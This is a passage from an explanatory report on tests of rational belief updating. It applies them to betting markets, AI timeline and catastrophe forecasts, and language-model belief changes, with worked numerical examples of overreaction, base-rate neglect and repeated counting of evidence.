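With cards and basketball, the researchers could calculate how strong the evidence was. That is impossible for most real forecasts, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time left until the outcome as a substitute. Today's news is weak evidence about where the stock market will be in three months, but strong evidence about where it will be tomorrow. If people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, movement should exceed uncertainty reduction early and fall below it near the end.

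The analyst has to choose the substitute in advance. The time remaining until the outcome works because it is known before the news arrives, so a rational forecaster's expected excess movement is zero however much time is left. Sorting price changes by how much uncertainty actually fell would not work, because a large fall may just be luck.

They divided each Betfair match into 24 periods and, for each sport, averaged the movement and uncertainty reduction in each period across all matches. They then fitted a straight line predicting movement from uncertainty reduction. If beliefs are rational, the line has a constant of 0 and a slope of 1. A positive constant means beliefs move too much when little uncertainty is being resolved, and a slope below 1 means this excess shrinks and may reverse as the evidence gets stronger.

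| Market | Constant | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 0.0009 | 0.918 |
| Basketball | 0.0018 | 0.806 |
| Baseball | 0.0026 | 0.889 |
| Ice hockey | 0.0018 | 0.945 |
| American football | 0.0015 | 0.912 |
| S&P 500 options | 0.0060 | 0.733 |

Every line differs from the rational line in the predicted direction. A price that rose three points and fell back three points in each period, without anyone learning anything, would produce a constant of 0.0018. In basketball, prices switched from too much movement to too little around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans in the experiment had switched. The overall Betfair figure of 1.01 therefore averages early overreaction and late underreaction.

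The last row comes from options on the S&P 500 share index, whose prices imply probabilities for the index's value on the date the options expire. The data cover 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018. Option prices also reflect investors' dislike of risk, and the row includes an adjustment for it. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction until about ten trading days before expiry. Until a few weeks before expiry, the implied probabilities kept moving back and forth while uncertainty barely fell.

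### Weak daily news about AI

Someone who forecasts AGI by 2036 and reads about AI every day is like an options trader months before the options expire. Most of what they read is weak evidence on its own. The card formula gives a sense of what could happen.

Suppose the forecaster starts at 20% and reads ten independent news items over several weeks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of AGI. Their combined likelihood ratio is 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6, so she should end at 39%. If she reacts to each item as the card players did, she ends at 52%. If the same evidence arrived as one item with a likelihood ratio of 2.6, she would reach only 37% under the formula.

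She counted each of the ten items once, but her final probability is about the same as if she had judged every item correctly and counted five or six of them twice. Overreaction to weak evidence can therefore look like repeated counting in the published probabilities. A forecaster who follows the news closely has many opportunities to make both errors.

AI forecasters may not behave this way. Participants who had practised the card task longer made smaller errors, so experienced forecasters may overreact less. Participants also reacted less to several cards shown together than to one card of the same total strength, so forecasters might overreact less if they read a weekly summary instead of each item as it comes out.

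The theory's assumptions also may not hold for AI news. In the published version of their paper, Augenblick and colleagues say the theory doesn't cover some cases, including people who ignore very weak information and people who are unsure which way the information points. It's obvious which team a basket favors, but a new AI model that does well on one benchmark and poorly on another might support either short or long timelines. The theory predicts that people who are unsure of the direction will generally underreact.

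Time to resolution is also a less reliable proxy for the strength of news in questions about AI. A basketball game has a fixed end, and its most informative moments tend to come late. For a question about AGI by 2036, decisive evidence could arrive in 2028, or very little could arrive before 2035. An analyst can still compare movement on distant and near deadlines, but some news about a distant deadline may be strong.

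The wording of a question can also matter. In *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) gave participants the same signals for two tasks. People underreacted when inferring the underlying state and overreacted when revising forecasts of future outcomes. The gap arose largely because they used different mental shortcuts for the two tasks. By analogy, a forecaster might respond too little to a test result when asked how capable today's models are, and too much when asked what models will do next year. Nearly all the published probabilities in this report are answers to the second kind of question.

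### Language models that reason without new evidence

Language models are convenient to test this way because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person who remembers earlier answers.

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models answered forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, discussed contested opinions from an internet forum, and predicted whether a conference would accept scientific papers. In most of the analysis, the models reasoned step by step before reaching a conclusion. A second language model read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the belief expressed at each stage.

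He and colleagues use a different measure from excess movement. They fit a line that predicts the change in belief from the previous belief, and call its slope the Martingale Score. The score should be zero for a rational forecaster. A positive score means that higher beliefs tend to be followed by larger rises or smaller falls, which the researchers call entrenchment.

The relationship between the two measures follows from the formula for the excess movement of one step, (2p − 1)(p − p′). Averaged over many steps, it equals

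−2 × slope × (variance of the earlier beliefs) − (2 × average earlier belief − 1) × (average change)

The second part is zero if the average belief is 50% or the average change is zero. Entrenchment then means too little movement and a negative slope means too much, but otherwise the two measures can disagree.

With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.037 means a belief ten points higher predicts a change 0.37 points higher at the next reasoning step. These differences can add up over a long chain of steps. Telling the models to think critically reduced the average slope across all subjects only from 0.075 to 0.072.

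Random, independent errors in measuring the beliefs can't explain this result, because they would make entrenchment look weaker than it is. If the second model rates an early belief too high by chance, the change that follows looks too low, which pushes the slope down.

When two copies of a model debated opposite sides of a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. But on paper reviews, debate often produced larger positive slopes than ordinary reasoning.

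He and colleagues also compared the slopes with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. On forecasting questions, setups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, the models did slightly better than that when the slope was near zero, and worse when it was about 0.04.

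### Language models that receive new data

Akke and colleagues found the opposite error. They asked five models to search for the best option in seven scientific datasets, on problems such as improving a protein or choosing the conditions for a chemical reaction. At each step, a model proposed a batch of experiments, then saw the results. Its beliefs were the probabilities it gave to each ingredient or setting being in the best combination.

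After the correction, average excess movement was positive at every step and the slope that He and colleagues use was negative, so both measures pointed to overreaction. The largest changes came after the first results, when the models discarded much of their prior beliefs. Later changes were closer to rational.

The researchers checked whether the models' explanations merely exaggerated how far their beliefs had changed. They calculated a second set of beliefs from the experiments each model chose, and these agreed well with the beliefs taken from the explanations (a correlation of 0.76). They also tested three versions of the instructions. One gave the full chemical names and properties, another replaced the names with generic labels, and the third removed the chemistry altogether. The models overreacted in all three, whether or not they had useful background knowledge.

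The two studies' findings most likely differ because only one study supplied new evidence. He and colleagues studied what happens when a model keeps reasoning about a question, and they note that they did not test its response to outside evidence. Akke and colleagues supplied fresh results at every step. A model could easily make both errors, becoming more convinced of its first opinion while it reasons alone and then giving that opinion too little weight when it gets new data.

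Other differences may contribute. Akke and colleagues used newer models, such as GPT-5.4, and corrected for noise that would have made their models appear to overreact even more. The questions also differed. A scientific dataset gives clear numerical feedback, but a debate about a contested opinion may never produce a result that contradicts the model.

The models that overreacted may have counted old results more than once, because each prompt included all the earlier results along with the new ones. Or they may have counted each result once but treated it as stronger evidence than it was. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could do so by repeating an old result without adding a new one and checking whether the model's beliefs move again.

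## Why a rational forecaster can trend or fail the test

Many people who follow AI have grown more worried about it year after year. Each new model raises their probability of a catastrophe a little, and hardly anything lowers it. Others often complain that these people update too slowly, and that if they can see their probability keeps rising, they should work out where it is heading and adopt that probability now. The AI safety advocate Connor Leahy tweeted this advice as "just update all the way, bro".

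The complaint relies on the martingale property, which requires today's belief to equal the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs. But a forecaster's record shows only one of the possible courses of events that this average covers.

### Carlsmith's 5%

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a careful version of the complaint in a 2023 essay, using himself as an example. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's), and a 65% chance that someone would develop AI advanced and agentic enough to pose the risk by then. If all the risk comes from such systems, his figures imply about an 8% chance (5/65) of catastrophe once they exist. Carlsmith was therefore predicting that he would still be about 92% confident of survival when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. On reflection,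 he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

He blames the difficulty of taking distant events seriously. He had expected language models to improve fast, but part of him was still surprised when he used them. One of his examples concerns GPT-6, then a future model. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But from a distance she may imagine that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise her probability only to 20%, which gives 18% today. Her next belief will be 42% on average, so the step adds (2 × 0.18 − 1)(0.18 − 0.42) = 0.15 to her expected excess movement. The movement test can detect this error because her belief tends to rise towards 50%.

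Carlsmith also says that people should see at most a 1/x chance of their probability ever growing to x times its present size. Someone at 1% should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and has since called even that too high. Someone at that figure should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%.

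Carlsmith's revision is unremarkable by this standard, because a rational forecaster can double a 5% belief up to half the time. If his new figure was exactly 10%, his movement plus his present uncertainty was 1.95 times his starting uncertainty. A rational forecaster would reach a ratio that high at most 51% of the time.

The argument also depends on whether the future belief deserves trust. Carlsmith mentions someone with a flying phobia who knows their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they board. They shouldn't raise it now, because the later estimate is the mistaken one. On AI, he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, but he says this is a judgement call. A predictable rise can mean that the early belief was too low or that the later one is too high.

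### Predictable directions

A rational forecaster can sometimes predict which way her belief will probably move next. Suppose she is at 80% and is about to receive news that points to the correct outcome 60% of the time. Favourable news has a 56% chance and would take her to 86%. Unfavourable news has a 44% chance and would take her to 73%. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger, so the average is still 80%. If many such items arrive one after another, her belief will probably trend upwards, because she thinks the event is 80% likely to happen.

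Suppose her 80% is well calibrated and a critic who has noticed the upward tendency jumps to 99%. The critic will be closer to the outcome four times in five and will seem to have been ahead of her each time. But the critic's average Brier score will be 0.196, worse than the 0.160 for staying at 80%, because a 99% forecast scores very badly when the event doesn't happen.

Extrapolation can also fail within a year. Kokotajlo's median dates moved later at four successive updates up to January 2026. Someone who extrapolated that trend would not have predicted the move to earlier dates that the AI Futures Project reported in April.

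The same arithmetic applies in reverse to people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. They should usually expect to become less worried, and Carlsmith considers it a red flag if they keep getting more worried. He allows for exceptions, including one suggested by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts. In her example, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your probability of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign a mile ahead. You will most likely see no sign, and your probability of dying will rise to 10%, although you will probably survive.

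A person who thinks AGI is likely, and that it carries a small risk, is in a similar position. Each year without a slowdown in AI makes them a little more worried, until AGI arrives and probably turns out to be safe. This trend is rational only if they can't learn much in advance about how dangerous AGI will be. Even then, it justifies only a small rise. Someone who goes from 8% to 50% when no sign of a slowdown appears must have learned something else or made a mistake.

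The post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives a case where the rise can be much larger. Someone might believe that AI will cause an apocalypse unless somebody discovers how to align it, which could happen at any time. Each month without a discovery leaves less time for one, so their probability of an apocalypse rises slightly. A convincing solution would lower it sharply, and the small chance of that fall each month balances the much likelier small rise.

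According to the post, updating all the way is sometimes right. If a forecaster's low probability rests on one specific obstacle to dangerous AI and that obstacle disappears, the probability should change at once. Outsiders find it hard to tell when this applies because people rarely publish the full reasoning behind their probabilities. A commenter added that a forecaster's probability can also rise steadily because they repeatedly update on information that isn't independent, in which case they should lower it again.

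When a forecaster's probability keeps rising, it is useful to ask what would have caused a large fall and how likely that seemed. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. A probability formed that way can rise with bad news but can't fall with good news, so there is no chance of a large fall to balance the rises.

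### Three chances to make a gaffe

An example from Augenblick and Rabin shows a steady trend alongside the other histories that could have happened. A politician must get through all three rounds of a campaign to win, and each round has an even chance of a fatal gaffe. A rational observer therefore starts with a 1/8 probability that he wins, and the observer's initial uncertainty is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64.

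| What happens | Chance | Beliefs that he will win | Movement | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffe in round 1 | 1/2 | 1/8, 0 | 1/64 | −6/64 |
| Gaffe in round 2 | 1/4 | 1/8, 1/4, 0 | 5/64 | −2/64 |
| Gaffe in round 3 | 1/8 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 21/64 | 14/64 |
| No gaffe | 1/8 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 21/64 | 14/64 |

In the last row the belief doubles every time and never falls. Still, there is no expected trend, because at every point the belief is as likely to drop to zero as to double. A critic who saw only this history might say that the observer should have gone to 100% after the first round, but that would be a mistake, because half of the politicians who survive the first round make a gaffe in the second.

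Every update the observer makes is correct, but their movement in the winning history is still three times the starting uncertainty. The average movement over the four rows, weighted by their probabilities, is 7/64, which equals the starting uncertainty, as it should.

The observer would also have moved three times as much as expected if the politician had slipped in the last round. A steady trend is therefore not the same as high movement, and can even come with too little movement. If the politician had a 90% chance of surviving each round, the observer's forecast would start at 73% and probably rise steadily through 81% and 90% to 100%. Movement would then be only 0.025, compared with a starting uncertainty of 0.198.

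In a long trend made of small steps, the squared changes add up to nearly zero, so excess movement is roughly the final uncertainty minus the starting uncertainty. A slow rise from 5% to 50% has an excess of about 0.20. If the rise continues to 95%, the excess returns to about zero. The same gradual drift therefore looks suspicious under the movement test at 50% but not at 95%.

### A bad start or bad updating

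Augenblick and Rabin's null hypothesis is that the forecaster updates by Bayes's rule and starts with a belief equal to the real chance of the event. A forecaster can fail the test because either condition is false.

In the laboratory example, suppose the milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in time, but a forecaster starts at 5%. A good result takes her to 17% and a bad one to 1.3%, and both updates are correct for someone who started at 5%. She thinks a good result has a 23% chance, but the true chance is 32%. Her next belief therefore averages 6.4% rather than staying at 5%, which adds 0.013 to her expected excess movement. If more results follow, they will probably continue to be better than she expects, and her beliefs will tend to drift upwards.

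The movement test hardly ever caught the simulated forecaster who started at 60% instead of 50%. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that this may be an advantage for researchers who care more about flawed reasoning than about bad starting beliefs. A simpler test, which asks whether the average change in belief is zero, was much better at noticing the error:

| Test | 10 sequences | 30 sequences | 100 sequences |
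|---|---|---|---|
| Movement test | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Average change in belief | 11% | 20% | 52% |

The bad starting belief had so little effect on the movement test partly because it was 60%, which is close to 50%, where the test can't detect such an error. Forecasts of AI catastrophe often start at 5% or lower, where a bad starting belief has far more effect.

With a long enough record, an analyst can compare the excess movement below 50% with the excess above it. A forecaster who started too low tends to drift upwards, which adds excess movement while the belief is below 50% and subtracts it once the belief is above. In Augenblick and Rabin's model of a single signal, overreaction and base-rate neglect produce positive excess on both sides of 50%. So a forecaster whose beliefs move too much below 50% and too little above it probably began with the wrong belief. Carlsmith's two figures are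 both far below 50%, so an analyst can't make this comparison for him.

### The true chance of something that happens once

The real chance of winning a baseball game has a fairly clear meaning, because thousands of teams have been in similar positions. There is no collection of similar worlds in which to count how often AGI arrives before 2029.

One could define the real chance as the chance given the full state of the world. Companies' plans and the difficulty of the remaining problems may already have largely settled whether AGI will arrive before 2029, in which case the real chance is close to 0 or 1 and nearly everyone's starting belief is wrong. A sensible forecaster who gave 10% to an event that was already certain would have an excess of 0.72 when it happened. Under this definition, a failed test mostly shows that the forecaster couldn't know the outcome in advance.

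"The real chance" could also mean the probability that the evidence supported at the time. This makes the null hypothesis worth testing, but people disagree about what the evidence supports. An analyst who claims that 5% was too low in 2021 needs an argument about AI, which the movement test was supposed to make unnecessary.

For AI, the test is best understood as checking forecasters against their own earlier probabilities, which doesn't require a real chance. Someone who says 10% today and updates rationally should expect zero excess movement under their own probabilities, whatever news they think might come. Ville's inequality also holds under those probabilities. If the forecaster is rational, a ratio of 20 therefore means that something has happened to which they gave a chance of at most 5%. Carlsmith uses his 1/x limit in the same way when he compares his later estimate with his own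 5%.

Even on this reading, a rejection doesn't show whether the forecaster had a bad initial belief or updated badly, as with the forecaster who jumped from 1% to 50%. A forecaster can also pass the test while being badly wrong about the world, as long as their beliefs are consistent with one another.

### Learning from only one history

Evidence can take longer than a lifetime to correct a bad starting belief. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) examines professional forecasts of the three-month US Treasury bill rate. From 1981 to 2019, forecasts made a year ahead were too high by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The errors also tended to repeat, with a correlation of 0.30 between one quarter's error and the next. A forecaster who knew how interest rates behave would have a correlation of zero.

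Economists have often taken such patterns as evidence of irrationality. Farmer and colleagues point out that the usual tests assume forecasters know the correct model of interest rates, which nobody does. They simulated forecasters who have to learn it. In their model, the interest rate is the sum of a lasting part and a temporary part that fades. The forecasters don't know how much of each change is lasting, and they can learn little about it from a few years of data, because a lasting rise and a slowly fading one look almost the same at first.

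The learners began in 1951 believing that lasting changes were probably small, which was reasonable because the gold standard had long kept rates stable. They then updated on the actual data by Bayes's rule. They underestimated how long the rise of the 1960s and 1970s would last, and then did the same with the fall that followed. Their forecast errors had the same main patterns as the professionals'.

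To check that the starting beliefs were responsible, the economists simulated 500 histories of 275 quarters for each of three sets of starting beliefs. The table gives the average correlation between successive one-quarter errors, and the slope that relates each error to the forecaster's latest revision. A positive slope means the revisions were too small, and a negative slope means they were too large.

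| Learners' starting beliefs | Correlation of errors | Slope on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the truth | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Changes fade too quickly | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Changes last too long | −0.34 | −0.52 |

All these learners updated perfectly, but the second group seemed to underreact and the third to overreact. After 70 years they were still far from the truth and approaching it very slowly.

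The learners' errors would average zero over all the histories they thought possible, weighted by the probability they gave each one. But only one history happened, and in that one they were surprised in the same direction for decades. AI forecasters may be in this position. Someone who initially expected the rapid progress of the early 2020s to fade soon would have been surprised in the same direction many times, and raised their probability of early AGI each time. Adding questions to the record doesn't help much, because the forecasts for 2028, 2030 and 2036 all rest on the same view about the pace of progress.

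Farmer and colleagues showed that rational learning can produce such errors, but real forecasters may still have been irrational. The researchers kept their learners' starting beliefs fairly spread out, but chose them partly to match the patterns they wanted to explain. A defender of almost any AI forecaster could likewise find starting assumptions that make the record look rational. The first published probability restricts this defence, because the 1/x limit holds whatever the starting assumptions.

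### Changing a forecast without new evidence

Forecasters also change their minds because they hear a better argument or find a mistake in a calculation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. The group attributed much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. A revision like this can come from better modelling, even if nothing in the world has changed.

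The standard theory doesn't allow for such changes, because an ideal Bayesian knows every logical consequence of her beliefs and so never discovers an argument or corrects a formula. Commenters on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* disagreed about whether the martingale property still holds without that assumption. One thought it was unclear what the property means when "evidence" includes reweighing old considerations. Another replied that it also holds in radical probabilism, a theory in which a person can rationally change her beliefs without becoming certain of any new fact.

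The second commenter seems right about changes that a forecaster can anticipate. If she expects a week of careful thought to raise her probability from 10% to 20%, she already has a reason to raise it. She should also allow for errors in her model before she finds them. Kokotajlo may have done this, since his own median for AGI moved by less than a year between August 2025 and January 2026, although the rebuilt model differed from the old one by several years. But nobody can list the arguments they haven't thought of yet, so a forecaster may not know how more thinking would change her probability on average.

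Better modelling may not move a forecast much. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported noticeably better modelling and evidence, only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence. If that confidence means a narrower range of dates, their probabilities for deadlines well before or after the median moved closer to 0% or 100%. Such changes reduce uncertainty with little movement, so they count as negative excess.

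Leaving out every change that the forecaster attributes to a corrected model is risky. People are more likely to recheck a model when its answer looks wrong, so the omitted changes may mostly go in one direction. It is safer to calculate the result with and without them.

Some changes in belief come only from what happens to be on a forecaster's mind. Carlsmith has days when he can't see how AI could go well and others when the argument for catastrophe sounds oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once. The movement test is poor at detecting these swings. Someone who goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times has a ratio of 2.25, which a rational forecaster could reach up to 44% of the time.

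A test designed for those two levels is much stricter. A rational forecaster at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30%. From 30%, the chance of returning to 20% is at most 7/8, because the probability that the event won't happen has to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten round trips is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%. The analyst must choose the two levels before seeing the record.

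Forecasters shouldn't refuse to correct themselves in order to pass any of these tests. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic with Thorstad's number who comes to believe that 20% is right. The earlier number allowed at most a one in a million chance of moving to 20%, so the sceptic might be tempted to move only a little. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and giving the better number. The sceptic would then fail the movement test because of the original mistake, but would have a more accurate forecast.

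### Records that survive a catastrophe

Forecasts of human extinction have a further problem. Every record that anyone can study comes from a history in which extinction has not happened, because otherwise nobody would be left to read it.

Suppose a rational forecaster gives a 20% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly over the period and with no warning. Each safe year lowers the probability, to 18% after one year, 11% after five and zero after ten. With yearly updates, a reader who checks the forecasts after ten safe years would find total movement of about 0.004, only a fortieth of the 0.16 expected from the starting uncertainty. Nearly all of the expected movement comes from the 20% of histories that end in extinction, where the belief jumps to 100% and total movement averages 0.78.

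Warnings don't remove the bias. In histories where the event never happens, a rational belief p falls at each step by an average of

(expected movement of the step) / (1 − p)

For the forecaster at 20% who is waiting for the laboratory's result, expected movement is 0.042. In the histories that people survive to study, the forecaster's probability falls by an average of 0.042/0.8, or 5.3 percentage points. Beliefs fall faster in these histories when the news is more informative.

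This fall makes movement look too small when the belief is below 50% and too large when it is above 50%. A forecaster who gives extinction a 90% chance and survives must lower that belief past 50%, and will appear to have moved too much.

The bias is small for forecasts that are still open, because the only missing histories are those in which the catastrophe has already happened. In the ten-year example, these are 2% of histories after the first year. The bias becomes serious if someone later pools many resolved questions about extinction. An analyst can avoid it by using questions about smaller disasters, such as an AI accident that kills a hundred people, because someone will survive to record the answer either way.

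Survival can't explain why some people's worries keep rising, because a rational forecaster's probability of catastrophe tends to fall in histories where no catastrophe happens. In those histories, the chance that it doubles from 5% to 10% is at most 47%, compared with at most 50% across all histories.

People also disagree about whether they can treat their own survival as evidence, since they could not have observed anything else. Carlsmith sets this question aside when he says that a sceptic should relax as time passes without disaster. If survival isn't evidence, the forecaster in the example has less reason to lower her probability after each safe year. If she then kept her forecast steady, an analyst who thinks survival is evidence would think she was being stubborn.

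## What repeated counting does to the test

A forecaster who counts the same evidence more than once makes an error, but the movement test doesn't always show it as too much movement. While a question is still open, this error can produce a positive result, a negative one or none at all.

### A model with two exponents

Augenblick and Rabin describe faulty updating by adding two exponents to Bayes's rule:

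new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

For a rational forecaster, α and β both equal 1. A β above 1 means overreaction, a β below 1 means underreaction, and an α below 1 means base-rate neglect. Augenblick and Rabin call an α above 1 confirmation bias, because it exaggerates whatever the forecaster already believed.

The forecaster at 20% waiting for a laboratory's test result can illustrate all four errors. A good result has a 32% chance and a likelihood ratio of 4, and a bad result has a likelihood ratio of 1/4.

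| Error | After a good result | After a bad result | Average next belief | Expected excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.9% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 80% | 1.5% | 26.6% | 0.040 |
| Underreaction (β = 1/2) | 33% | 11% | 18.2% | −0.011 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 1/2) | 67% | 11% | 28.9% | 0.053 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 20% | 1.5% | 7.4% | −0.075 |

The signs in the last column are the same for any single signal of this symmetric kind, as long as the starting belief is correct and isn't exactly 50%. Under base-rate neglect with α at 1/2, for example, the forecaster updates as if she had started at 33% instead of 20%, so both of her possible new beliefs are too high, and their average moves from 20% towards 50%.

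Overreaction makes her belief too high after a good result and too low after a bad one. These errors don't cancel, because evidence against her current belief can move it further than evidence for it. Squaring the likelihood ratio adds 30 points to her belief after a good result but subtracts only about four after a bad one.

Augenblick and Rabin don't think of the exponents as fixed personality traits. People tend to infer too much from small samples and far too little from large ones, so the same person could have a β above 1 in one situation and below 1 in another.

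Counting a signal twice at one moment means multiplying the odds by its likelihood ratio twice, which is the same as setting β to 2. The overreaction row therefore also describes a forecaster who judges the test result correctly but counts it twice. If she reads five commentaries that add nothing to the result and treats each as a separate result of the same strength, β is 5 and her belief goes from 20% to 99.6%. No test that uses only her probabilities can distinguish this from treating one result as far stronger than it is.

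### One signal counted three ways

Counting the same evidence again later has a different effect. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and receives one signal that is correct 75% of the time, so a favourable signal has a likelihood ratio of 3. She learns nothing else until the outcome is known. The table shows her beliefs after a favourable signal. The excess movement is the same after an unfavourable one.

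| How she counts the signal | Beliefs before the outcome | Excess before the outcome | Expected total movement | Expected excess once the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 50%, 75% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Twice at once | 50%, 90% | 0 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Once, then again a period later | 50%, 75%, 90% | −0.075 | 0.295 | 0.045 |

If she counts the signal once, her first step adds 0.0625 of movement. The outcome then takes her from 75% to 100% three times in four and to 0% otherwise, which adds 0.1875 on average. The total is 0.25, which equals her starting uncertainty.

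If she counts the signal twice at once, she goes to 90%, a movement of 0.16. The signal is still correct only 75% of the time, so the outcome adds 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21, and the total is 0.37. All of the excess appears when she learns the outcome, because her only earlier step started at 50%, where the test can't detect an error.

In the third case she updates correctly to 75%, then hears the same signal discussed and moves to 90%. The second step has an excess of (2 × 0.75 − 1)(0.75 − 0.90) = −0.075. Until the outcome is known, she appears to move too little, because her uncertainty has fallen by 0.16 and her movement is only 0.085. The outcome adds 0.12 to the excess on average, which makes the expected total positive.

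Her excess varies widely around that average. The signal is right three times in four, in which case she goes from 90% to 100% and her final excess is −0.155. When it is wrong, she falls from 90% to 0% and her final excess is 0.645. An analyst who looked at only one resolved question would therefore usually find that she moved too little.

More recounting makes the contrast larger. If she kept recounting the signal until she was practically certain, her excess would be about −0.16 before the outcome and an expected 0.09 afterwards. Most public forecasts about AGI don't have an outcome yet, so someone who started near 50% and became nearly certain by going over the same few results would look too steady under the movement test, at least for now.

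### Recounting from a low starting belief

Many forecasts of AI catastrophe start far below 50%, and for those the sign is often reversed. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 5% probability and reads a report of an AI incident, which is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. She later hears the incident discussed on a podcast and reads about it again in a newsletter, and each time she updates as if the evidence were new.

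| Update | Belief | Excess movement of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | |
| Report | 9.5% | 0.041 |
| Podcast | 17.4% | 0.064 |
| Newsletter | 29.6% | 0.080 |

Her total excess is 0.18. About 0.04 comes from the one update she should have made, and the other 0.14 from the two recounts. The single-sequence test still wouldn't reject, because her movement plus her present uncertainty is 4.9 times her starting uncertainty, and a rational forecaster could reach that ratio up to 20% of the time.

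A recount adds excess movement when it pushes the belief towards 50% and subtracts it when it pushes the belief away from 50%. If the report had been equally strong evidence against a catastrophe, counting it three times would have taken her from 5% to 0.7%, with excess movement of −0.04.

The upward recounts matter more on average. If such reports are correct two times in three, and 5% is the right starting belief, the chance of a worrying report is 35% and the chance of a reassuring one is 65%. The average excess after three counts is 0.35 × 0.184 − 0.65 × 0.040, or about 0.04. So repeated counting tends to produce too much movement for someone at 5%, even while the question is still open, whereas delayed recounting produces too little for someone at 50%.

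The two effects can partly cancel in a pooled record. Suppose the same forecaster also gives 60% to AGI by 2036, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 2 for that question too. Counting the report three times takes her from 60% to 92%, and the two recounts contribute −0.10. The sum of this and the 0.14 from the catastrophe question is only 0.04, although she made the same mistake on both questions.

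### Different errors with the same score

To see how large the errors have to be, Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who start at 50%, receive signals that are each correct 75% of the time, and learn the outcome after 20 periods. They changed one exponent at a time and kept the other at 1. The table gives normalized excess movement, which is 1 for a rational forecaster.

| Value of the exponent | On the signal (β) | On the old odds (α) |
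|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 2.44 |
| 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.87 |
| 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.90 |

In this setting, the score is almost equal to β. The political forecasters' average score of 1.2 could therefore mean that they overweighted signals by about 20%. It could equally mean that α was about 0.94, so that they gave their earlier beliefs only slightly too little weight.

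Repeated counting can produce a similar score. A forecaster who counts every fifth signal twice gives signals 20% too much weight on average, so she would probably score around 1.2 as well. In the single-signal example, the forecaster who recounted the signal a period later has an expected score of 0.295/0.25, or 1.18.

A forecaster with base-rate neglect makes nearly the opposite mistake. Each time she updates, she gives less weight to everything she learned before. With α at 0.95, a signal loses half its weight after about 14 newer ones, and even an endless series of signals never counts for more than 20 signals at full weight. Her score is too high because she counts old evidence less than once. An adviser who saw the score and told her to give old evidence less weight would make her forecasts worse.

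Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) show in *Base-Rate Neglect* that someone with this bias is too moderate on average, yet her beliefs keep moving because they always reflect the latest signals. She never becomes certain, however much evidence arrives. Evidence that supports her view can even lower her confidence. For example, if her belief is at 90% and α is 0.9, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour lowers it to 88.8%.

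The best-known evidence for base-rate neglect is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Benjamin and colleagues describe. Participants read short descriptions of people and gave the probability that each one was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that 70% were engineers, and the other that 30% were. The first group's odds should have been about 5.4 times the second group's, however they interpreted the descriptions. On average the first group said 55% and the second said 50%, so the ratio of their odds was only about 1.2. In the two-exponent model, that corresponds to an α of about 0.12, a far larger error than is needed to produce a test score of 1.2.

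Benjamin and colleagues also warn that an analyst who ignores base-rate neglect can misjudge how people weigh new evidence. If the evidence contradicts the earlier belief, a person who underweights both may seem to overweight the evidence, because she gives the earlier belief too little weight. If the evidence supports the earlier belief, she seems to underweight the evidence more than she does.

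The type of error matters in practice to anyone who relies on the forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin simulated bets between each biased forecaster and a rational one. In every period, the two traded a contract that pays 1 if the event happens, at a price halfway between their beliefs. The biased forecaster lost an average of 0.08 in total with β at 1.15 and 0.14 with α at 0.95, although her normalized score was slightly lower in the second case.

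### Why the two parts of the score don't settle it

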